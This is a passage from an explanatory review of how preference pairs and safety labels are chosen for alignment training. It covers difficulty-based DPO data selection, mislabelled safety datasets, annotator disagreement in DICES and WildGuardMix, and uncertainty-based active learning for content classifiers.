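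Dropping hard pairs also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Many of the harder pairs involved mathematics, though part of the fall came from correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points.

All this evidence concerns general helpfulness. The datasets contain mostly ordinary questions and tasks, and the benchmarks measure chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge. The study did not test whether dropping hard pairs makes a model more or less likely to answer harmful requests.

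A later study reproduced only part of the gain. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with Selective DPO and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%, which suggests that longer responses explain much of the improvement. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had further training, Selective DPO reached a win rate of only 1.1%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary DPO. A gap that large may reflect a problem with the run or its settings more than with the idea.

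Pang and colleagues used a simpler score and still found that hard pairs hurt DPO. UltraFeedback includes a language model's rating of each response, and they used the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' ratings as the margin. About half of the pairs had a gap below 1 point. When they trained separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the pairs with the widest gaps gave the best results and those with the narrowest gave the worst. Because the three subsets were the same size, the amount of data can't explain the difference.

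The reward margin can grow even as the model becomes less likely to write the chosen response. In the Wi-Fi example, the refusal's log probability rose by 10 and the list's fell by 10, but the margin would also have been 2 if the refusal's had fallen by 5 and the list's by 25. DPO rewards the difference, so the loss would improve in either case. Researchers call this fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. It is especially likely when the two responses are similar, because they share so much of their wording.

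Pang and colleagues kept the hard pairs but trained on them differently, using DPO on the easier pairs and then supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 hardest. On Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 9.4% to 14.4%, although the result on a second chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. This approach may suit safety data, because either of two near-identical refusals to the Wi-Fi question is a good one to imitate, even though the two are too similar to make a useful comparison.

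### Keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the reverse. They compute each pair's implicit reward margin, which they call a gap, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that these pairs contribute most to training because, if all gaps are zero or positive, the training weight σ(−m) is greatest when the gap is zero.

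However, the method ranks pairs by the signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −3 comes before a pair with a gap of 0. Selection therefore starts with pairs in which the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable and leave them out of their argument, but the selection rule does not exclude them. If the rejected response scores higher in at least 10% of the pairs, every pair in the selected subset has a negative gap.

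The scoring model is usually not the model they go on to train. In the main experiments, it was a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been through preference training, with its earlier checkpoint as the reference. They used the selected pairs to train two other models. One was a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B, evaluated on RewardBench, which tests whether the model scores the better of two responses higher. The other was a chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO and evaluated on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the reward model's overall accuracy.

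| Training data | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected pairs beat a random sample of the same size on every dataset, but training on the full dataset did better on three of the four. On the safety part of RewardBench, the selected pairs beat the full dataset all four times, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. However, this result measures how well a reward model recognises the better response, and a good reward model doesn't guarantee a chat model that refuses harmful requests. On reasoning questions, selecting pairs from Skywork cut accuracy from 83.5% to 61.4%.

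The smallest gaps appear less useful. On SHP, the first 5% of the ranking gave 62.8% accuracy, well below the 68.8% from a random 10%, while the first 15% gave 71.1%. The 5% subset's smaller size may explain some of the difference, but wrong labels among the smallest gaps would produce the same pattern.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their opposite advice.

| | *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Qi and colleagues |
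|---|---|---|
| Model that scores the pairs | The model to be trained, after DPO on half of the dataset | Usually a different model that has already had preference training |
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% or 60% | Smallest-gap 10% |
| Model trained on them | Chat model | Reward model and chat model |
| Main tests | Chat benchmarks | RewardBench and AlpacaEval 2 |

The choice of scoring model made little difference when Qi and colleagues tested it on Skywork. Accuracy was 74.9% with a scoring model from the same Gemma checkpoint that they then trained as a reward model, and 75.9% with an outside Llama model. One might expect the choice to matter more, because a high validation loss means that the target model itself failed to learn the preference from similar data, while a pair with a small reward margin under an outside model may still be easy for the target model.

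The type of training probably explains more. A reward model scores responses but doesn't write them, so likelihood displacement can't affect it, and hard comparisons may be safer to use in training it. That doesn't explain the results for the chat models, which Qi and colleagues trained with DPO. The model trained on their selected 10% of UltraFeedback had a win rate of 19.5%, against 16.8% for the model trained on the full dataset, though the length-controlled rates were equal at 18.4%.

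Their experiments include a baseline called SDPO, which they attribute to the Selective DPO study. They say it favours pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, but Selective DPO doesn't use reward-model uncertainty. They also limited the baseline to 10% of the data, whereas Selective DPO keeps about half and does worse if it keeps only the very easiest pairs. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence against dropping hard pairs.

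For DPO on a chat model, the study by Pang and colleagues comes closest to a fair test because it compares equal-sized subsets, and its results favour easy pairs. But it used rating gaps, so the conflict will remain until someone trains the same model on equal numbers of pairs under both rules.

### Other scores called margins

Researchers also use "margin" for several other quantities. One is the *explicit* reward margin, which is a separate reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the same idea to image generators, ranking images with a reward model and treating closely ranked ones as hard pairs. An explicit margin reflects what the reward model has learned about the two responses, so it stays the same when the language model changes.

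Explicit and implicit margins can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work favoured pairs with large explicit margins and also pairs with small implicit ones, so a pair with large margins of both kinds is good training data by the first rule and poor data by the second. They proposed scoring each pair by subtracting the size of its implicit margin from the size of its explicit margin. A high score means that the reward model rates one response clearly above the other and the language model has yet to learn that difference. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this score gave length-controlled win rates 2.5 points higher than training on a random 40% for Llama-3-8B, and 6.2 points higher for Gemma-2-9B.

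DPO's implicit margin would have been zero for every pair because the models had not yet started preference training. Huang and colleagues instead used the log probability of each response divided by its length. Two studies that both report an "implicit margin" may therefore have computed different quantities.

Selecting pairs by margin also seems to give different pairs than selecting by loss. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, pairs with low, medium and high validation loss had heavily overlapping explicit margins, both from a reward model and from GPT-4's ratings.

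Curri-DPO, the method in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024), ranks the responses to each request and uses the ranking to build easy, medium and hard preference pairs. With four responses, the best is paired with the worst for the easy pair, with the third for the medium pair, and with the second for the hard pair. Training follows a curriculum from easy pairs to hard ones. The labels apply only within a request, so the responses in an "easy" pair for a subtle medical question may be much harder to tell apart than those in a "hard" pair for the Wi-Fi question.

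Other builders judge a pair's difficulty by which models wrote the responses, without comparing the responses themselves. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) treats GPT-4 against InstructGPT as an easy pair and ChatGPT against InstructGPT as a hard one. In an adaptation of Curri-DPO for *STAGE* (2026), a large Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response, and models with 0.6, 8 and 30 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The smallest model's responses made the easy pairs. Model size is a plausible stand-in for response quality on a mathematics problem, but all four models might refuse a plainly harmful request in similar words, and the responses in the "easy" pair would then be as hard to tell apart as those in the other pairs.

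Curri-DPO also shows most directly why these scores don't describe a request. The Wi-Fi question would appear in its dataset as easy, medium and hard at once. Averaging the scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average depends on which responses the builder included. Suppose the question has one pair with a margin of +2 (a refusal against a list of steps) and one with a margin of +0.1 (two similar refusals). The average loss is 0.39. If the builder adds three more pairs like the second, the average rises to 0.54, although the request and the scoring model haven't changed.

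### Safety training from easy to hard

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested difficulty scores on harmful requests. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals. They sampled one response from the starting model to each training request. A small text encoder then turned this response and the two responses in the pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. The margin is

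m = cos(sampled, chosen) − cos(sampled, rejected)

where cos measures the similarity of two embeddings and has a maximum of 1. If the model's response to the Wi-Fi question has a similarity of 0.4 to the refusal and 0.7 to the list of steps, the margin is −0.3 and the pair counts as hard.

This score uses no DPO loss or reward model and needs no prior preference training. It is closer to a failure rate based on a single response, because it depends on what the model wrote. But the starting models responded harmfully to between 73% and 94% of the requests in each test set, so they probably refused few of the training requests. Much of the ranking must then depend on how closely the model's harmful response happened to resemble the harmful response in the pair.

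The training method, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by this margin and divides them into three equal groups, from easy to hard. Within each group, training starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate. After a fraction t of the group's training steps, about the easiest √t of its pairs are available, which is half of them a quarter of the way through and 71% at the midpoint. When a group is finished, the current model becomes the new reference. This resets every implicit margin to zero and every training weight to 0.5, so pairs the model had already learned to rank can affect training again.

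Kumar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO and with three simpler ways of using the same scores. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI) and three training runs.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
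| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Three stages, random order within each (Curri-DPO) | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Across five jailbreak attacks, the average success rate fell from 37.4% with ordinary DPO to 20.9% with Staged-Competence. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones stayed below 2%, and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 1 to 3 points. Harmful responses fell more in harm categories with few training pairs.

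The first two rows of the table best isolate the effect of the difficulty score, because the methods differ only in the order of the pairs. Ordering by margin cut harmful responses by 3 to 6 points. For Qwen3-8B, that is well within the variation between runs, which reached 10 points on one test set. The larger improvements came from combining the order with growing pools and new reference models. None of the five methods trained from hard to easy or used the three stages with randomly assigned scores, so it's unclear how much of the final gain depends on knowing which pairs are hard.

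There was also much less to gain with ordinary safety-trained models. When Kumar and colleagues started with the original releases, ordinary DPO already reduced harmful responses to 6.7% or less on every test set. The biggest further improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, for Llama on SORRY-Bench. The experiments don't show whether to discard hard pairs, because Staged-Competence keeps them all and uses them last.

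### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Before training, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check the labels in two popular safety datasets. It rated every response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic. It rated 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only the 10,931 pairs (11.8%) with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, and released them as a new dataset, PiKacHHU.

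They describe the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as effectively inverted, but their figures suggest that real inversions, where the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, are rare. They published the share of pairs they kept, the share with an unsafe chosen response and the share with a safe rejected one. If they filtered pairs only by the judge's labels, we can calculate the share of inverted pairs from these three figures.

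| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contain two unsafe responses, and the chosen one is supposed to be the less harmful. Most pairs in HH-RLHF contain two safe responses, and the chosen one is usually the more helpful. Raters can correctly answer the question they were given and still produce labels that are unsuitable for teaching a model to refuse.

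On a separate sample of 200 responses, the judge agreed with human labels 93% of the time, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it labeled as safe a response that people considered unsafe. If it made the same kind of error here, even more of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe than its labels indicate, and somewhat fewer of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF are safe.

Pairs like these can look hard for reasons unrelated to the request. If both responses to the Wi-Fi question list ways into the network, a model that has learned to favour refusals has little basis for choosing between them. The margin will probably be near zero and the loss near 0.69, even though the request is straightforward.

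A reversed preference has a larger effect. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks for a senator's home address. The chosen response offers to help and asks what the question is, and the rejected response declines to give the address. A model that favours the refusal by a margin of 1 has a loss of 1.31 on this pair. With the labels swapped, its loss would be 0.31. Ranking by loss would class the pair as hard, and a rule that keeps the smallest signed gaps would probably select it. DPO would also give it a training weight of 0.73, which pushes the model away from the refusal.

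The highest-loss pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* show the same problem in general data. One request asks the model to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response punctuates it, while the chosen response also adds a long description of the coast. The study acknowledges that the most difficult pairs are likely to include wrong labels. Pairs near the 60% point of its ranking, where performance began to fall, had correct labels but involved long arithmetic or translation from Japanese into Filipino. High loss can therefore come from mistakes that a builder should fix or from real difficulty that a larger model could learn from.

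Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing scores. In one of their examples, a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 points higher. A signed comparison gives a gap of 11.7, which ranks the pair among the most valuable for training. Their method ignores the signs and subtracts 5.5 from 6.2. The result, 0.7, is below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the pair correctly ranks lower.

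The same calculation could discard a pair that safety training needs. Suppose the reward model correctly favours a refusal to the Wi-Fi question by 6.2 points, and the language model favours the list of steps by 5.5. The score is again 0.7, but this time the language model is wrong and the pair would help correct it. The two margins are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the responses to find out which score to trust.

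## Is a request hard when annotators disagree about it?

Suppose two of three annotators mark the question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi as harmful and the third marks it as safe. Dataset builders sometimes treat a vote like the third as a mistake and sometimes as evidence that the question is hard to label. The right choice depends on why the annotator disagreed, which the votes alone don't show.

### Scoring a split vote

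The simplest score is the share of raters in the minority, which runs from 0 when everybody agrees to 50% at an even split. Many studies use label entropy instead. If a share p of the raters mark an item unsafe, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all raters agree and 1 at an even split. With two labels, both scores rank items in the same order.

A 2–1 vote and a 40–20 vote both have an entropy of 0.92 bits, but the larger vote gives a much more precise estimate of how all potential raters would split. The 95% interval for the share who would side with the majority is 53% to 78% after the 40–20 vote and 9% to 99% after the 2–1 vote. Three raters can also produce only two entropy values, 0 and 0.92 bits. If 10% of all raters would call an item unsafe, a random panel of three splits on it 27% of the time. If raters are evenly divided, the panel is still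 unanimous 25% of the time.

Researchers also report disagreement through Cohen's kappa, which they calculate as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people who labelled 1,050 responses for Mishra and colleagues agreed on 92.6% of them. But both marked most responses safe, so they would have agreed on about 78% by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.67. Because kappa describes a whole set of items and its raters, it can show that a dataset is contested but can't rank the requests in it by difficulty.

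### DICES: 104 raters for every conversation

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured disagreement about safety with far more than the usual three to five raters. They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in the twelve combinations of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 and a total of 36,400 ratings. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each rated 60 to 70 times by people in India and the United States.

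For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe, so two raters who both rated a reply unsafe may have objected to different things. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Safety experts at Google also labelled every conversation. The raters' majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of them. On 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and on 4% the experts chose safe and the majority chose unsafe. Replacing the expert labels with the majority's would have changed about 105 of the 350 labels from unsafe to safe. Some of the disagreement may arise because the experts, who write the guidelines for raters, know the policy better.

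Which group agreed most depended on the score used. By a chance-corrected measure, Latine raters agreed with one another more than any other group did. By entropy, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. This may be because a group that marks nearly everything safe has low entropy but also high chance agreement.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both parts of DICES in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 marked the reply unsafe and 35 marked it safe. Black raters were more likely to mark it unsafe (70% of 23) than White raters (36% of 25). The groups are small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 60 percentage points, and the team chose the example because it was striking.

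Across all 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but combinations of the two did. Homan and colleagues estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 1,416 raters who scored how harmful 66 items were. Ethnicity and gender had no clear main effects, but scores varied with the raters' cultural values, and raters aged 18 to 24 gave slightly lower scores. A dataset builder who balances a panel by race alone could therefore miss much of the disagreement.

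Later studies estimated how many raters are needed to show that one model matches human judgments better than another. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item on one common error measure. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number for DICES rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. Three votes are probably also too few to rank individual items by disagreement, though that is a different task.

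### Why raters disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement to mistakes in doing the task, unclear policy and real differences in values. Missing context should count as a fourth cause, because neither a clearer policy nor a more careful rater can supply it. Raters could disagree about the Wi-Fi question for any of these four reasons.

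| Cause | Example | Is the request hard to label? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or a misread task | A rater clicks "safe" without reading | No | Check the raters and ask again |
| Unclear policy | The policy bans "hacking" without defining it | Only until somebody clarifies the policy | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing context | Some raters imagine a guest who has permission | Yes, for anyone who sees only the request | Supply the context or ask the user |
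| Values or background | Raters differ on how wrong it is to use someone's connection | Yes, and more votes only measure the split better | Decide whose judgment counts |

Careless raters can make easy items look contested. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters, 15% of the pool. If such raters stayed in and answered at random, a panel of three would split 21% of the time on items that every careful rater considers safe. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a 2026 study, describes the same problem in labels for election-related social media posts, where some workers ticked all true or all false when there were no quality checks.

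To find careless raters, Homan and colleagues looked for people who gave the same answer repeatedly, worked unusually fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often. The last test could also catch attentive raters with uncommon views. The team inspected suspicious raters' answers by hand before excluding 31 raters, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES labels to look for misread instructions and unclear policy. They listed features of each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model asks a follow-up question". For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted which combinations of features the rater would mark unsafe. They compared these rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels.

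Some raters marked conversations unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues class the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as gaps in the policy. But they acknowledge that the rules show what raters reacted to and not why. A rater who misread the instructions could have the same rules as one who rejected them on principle.

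Anthropic built HH-RLHF without a written definition of harm, to get more varied data. It asked crowdworkers to provoke a model and then choose the less harmful of its responses. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen responses. They judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% unhelpful because the model had failed to give a meaningful answer, and 11.8% acceptable.

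The auditors labelled 400 responses a second time to check their own consistency and got a kappa of 0.50, which measures agreement between the auditors, not between the original crowdworkers.

| Category | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |

The second set of counts adds up to 413, so at least one of them is a misprint. The totals still barely changed, but a kappa of 0.50 implies that about 30% of the individual responses changed category. The audit is therefore much better evidence about how much harmful material the dataset contains than about any one response. A difficulty score needs reliable labels for individual items.

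In general preference data, context and taste explain more of the disagreement than mistakes do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets of mostly ordinary requests. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted every cause that seemed to apply. Vague requests contributed to 20% of the disagreements in one dataset and 22% in the other, response length to 38% and 44%, and factual errors and other faults in the responses to 14% and 24%. These shares may not carry over to safety data, because length probably matters less when the request is harmful.

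### New labels for WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained three small classifiers on part of the dataset and kept prompts whose average predicted chance of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. Six university students then read these prompts without seeing the original labels. For each one, they described in a sentence what the user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

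After the team reduced the scale to safe or harmful, the students' labels differed from the earlier ones for 27.5% of the 1,275 prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise their aims, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. (The paper calls these shares of the prompts first labelled safe, but they average to 15.2% only as shares of all prompts in each group.) The higher rate for adversarial prompts fits the team's explanation that a disguise fools automated labelling more often than it fools people.

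The 27.5% applies only to prompts on which the classifiers were uncertain, so it doesn't mean that more than a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The students may also have been wrong about some of these prompts. On the 225 prompts with more than one annotation, their kappa was 0.55. Two people who each call half the prompts harmful would have that kappa if they disagreed on 22.5% of them, which is not far below the 27.5%. The other 1,050 prompts had only one annotation each, so each of their new labels is one student's opinion.

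The new labels are probably better on average, though the gain is small. With everything else held fixed, training a classifier on them instead of the original labels raised its average F1 on outside tests from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822.

Ferrao and colleagues also removed 222 of their 1,946 annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt for removal. Students could flag a prompt if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or if they preferred not to label it. A dataset designed to contain difficult prompts may therefore have lost some of the prompts that are hardest to label.

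### When the raters are language models

Oesterling and colleagues also list high-entropy examples from WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, another safety dataset. The votes come from five language models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, so these examples don't show disagreement among people. In one, a user asks what it costs to bribe a referee at a girls' soccer match and the response gives a price range. The models were split, and the dataset's label is safe. In another, the response refuses to supply the script of an unaired television episode, and the dataset's label is unsafe.

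Five yes-or-no votes can't produce an entropy above 0.97, yet the published values are 0.9999 and 1. The calculation must have used something other than one vote per model, perhaps repeated votes.

Pairs of these models disagreed on 10% to 20% of a BeaverTails subset about drugs and weapons. Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree more, and *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found higher agreement among language models than among people. But a lower overall rate doesn't show whether models and people disagree about the same items. Models that share a blind spot can all agree on an item that divides people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) has the same limitation, because it uses three language models to rate prompts adapted from DICES.

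### Noise to remove or information to keep?

The usual argument for majority voting is that it removes mistakes. If each rater independently gets 10% of labels wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A developer with a clear written policy can add that raters are there to apply it even when they disagree with it. On that view, a sincere vote against the policy is still an error, and an expert should settle contested items.

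Majority voting works when the policy already covers the case. It works badly when only some raters can recognise the harm, because it removes a minority's correct labels as effectively as it removes mistakes. Suppose a reply contains a coded threat that 10% of raters understand and the rest miss. A random panel of three then has only a 2.8% chance of marking the reply unsafe by majority vote.

| Votes from the panel of three | How often | Majority label | Entropy |
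|---|---|---|---|
| All miss the threat | 72.9% | Safe | 0 |
| One recognises it | 24.3% | Safe | 0.92 |
| Two or three recognise it | 2.8% | Unsafe | 0.92 or 0 |

In nearly three quarters of cases, the annotations show no sign of the threat, so the item looks safe and easy to label. Dropping contested items would remove most of the rest, including nearly every case in which an annotator noticed the threat.

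Larger panels make the problem worse if the builder keeps only the majority label. If a rater pool were 10% Black and 90% White, and each group judged the lynching conversation as it did in DICES, about 39% of raters would call it unsafe. A panel of three from this pool would label it unsafe about 34% of the time, and a panel of 101 only 1% or 2% of the time. In DICES itself, the majority called the reply unsafe, and balanced recruitment probably contributed to that result.

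There is also direct evidence that disagreement isn't all noise. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected judgments of how harmful prompts are, including prompts that divide opinion. Predictions tailored to individual annotators were more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which would not happen if the disagreement were only random mistakes. The annotators were all in the United States and the prompts were all in English, so the range of opinion elsewhere may be wider. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise argues that disagreement is often informative and that majority votes can hide harms to the people most exposed to them.

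When annotators' ratings are combined into a single label, a reward model trained on those labels can learn to favour one side of a divided vote almost as firmly as it favours a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues found this with a model trained on HelpSteer2, one of their two general datasets. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a preference, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most considered the responses tied.

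Oesterling and colleagues propose a way to keep minority judgments. They fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group in DICES and found that most groups had rules for conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A developer could add these rules to the majority's list and count a conversation as unsafe if it met any group's rules.

That would protect people from harms that others overlook, but it would also increase over-refusal. If ten groups' rules each wrongly flagged a different 3% of harmless replies, the combined list would flag 30%. The rules can also only make an item unsafe, never safe, so the method cannot represent a group that considers the majority too strict, for example about sexual health.

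Publishing individual votes lets each developer choose how to treat disagreement. A developer who cares most about missed threats can act on a single objection, while one measuring over-refusal can require broad agreement. Many datasets don't allow this choice. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement and combined the remaining annotations, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan et al., 2024), a study of Llama 2's refusals, two people labeled each of 21,504 outputs and a third settled any disagreement. If a dataset keeps only the settled label, its users can't tell which outputs divided the annotators.

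## Can a safety classifier's own uncertainty find the hard requests?

Collecting dozens of human votes on every request is slow and expensive. A safety classifier can score half a million requests far more cheaply, and each score shows how close the verdict was. Most current guard models are language models that give their verdict as a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model first computes a number, called a logit, for each possible word. Researchers convert the two logits into a probability that the request is harmful:

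p = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^s)

Here u is the logit for "unsafe" and s is the logit for "safe". A probability close to 0 or 1 means the classifier is confident, and dataset builders treat requests with probabilities in between as hard.

### Three scores for one request

Suppose a guard model gives the question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi a probability of 0.80, and the developer flags anything above 0.5. The simplest score is the distance from that threshold, which is 0.30. Another is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0.72 bits. The formula is the same as for split votes, with the classifier's probability in place of the share of raters.

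*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing what to label, lists several such scores, including least confidence, margin and entropy. With only two labels, these scores all rank requests in the same order as distance from 0.5, but with three or more, such as harm categories, their rankings can differ. If the developer flags only requests above 0.75 and measures distance from that threshold instead, the Wi-Fi question is just 0.05 away and counts as much harder, although its entropy is unchanged.

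The third score is disagreement among several classifiers. If two more classifiers give the question probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, two of the three flag it at a threshold of 0.5. The entropy of their votes is 0.92 bits, the same as for a 2–1 split among annotators.

### Ambiguous requests and unfamiliar ones

A classifier can be uncertain because a request is ambiguous or because it had too few similar examples in training. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) uses the standard terms, aleatoric uncertainty for the first and epistemic uncertainty for the second. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Labelled examples will teach a classifier a new slang term for a drug, but they won't show whether someone asking how to get onto a Wi-Fi network has permission to use it.

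Researchers often separate uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to lack of data by training several classifiers on different samples of the data. The entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies estimates the part due to ambiguity, and the difference between these two values estimates the part due to lack of data.

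| Request | Three predictions | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity | Lack of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor's Wi-Fi | 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.99 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Unfamiliar drug slang | 0.98, 0.65, 0.07 | 0.99 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.51 bits |

Both requests have the same average probability and the same 2–1 vote, so neither measure distinguishes them. But the classifiers mostly agree that the Wi-Fi question is a close call, while two of them are confident about the slang and contradict each other. The method fails if all the classifiers lack the same examples, because they may then agree on a wrong answer.

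Ambiguous requests are a poor use of a labelling budget. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) warns that people also tend to be less certain about the items a classifier is uncertain about, so choosing those items brings in more wrong labels. The students who relabelled uncertain prompts from WildGuardMix did often disagree with one another.

### Labelling the least certain requests

Active learning uses a model's predictions to decide what people should label next. In its best-known form, uncertainty sampling, a developer trains a classifier on a small labelled set and uses it to score a large unlabelled pool. People label the items with the least certain predictions, and the developer adds those to the training set and trains the classifier again.

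*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used classifier uncertainty to help choose text to label for its content filter. Harmful text was rare in real traffic, and only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. The team combined a random sample with text that scored above a threshold for some harm category and text that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

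To test this mix, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, it scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, labelled about 2,000 of them and retrained the classifier. For comparison, it ran the same procedure with purely random selection.

| Content | Share of random selection | Share of active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
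| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% |

In a batch of 2,000, that is about 13 hateful threats instead of fewer than one. The classifier also improved more in all eight categories than it did with random selection. However, the experiment tested the whole mix, so the results don't show what uncertainty sampling would have achieved alone. Items with high scores are likely to be harmful and may account for much of the higher yield.

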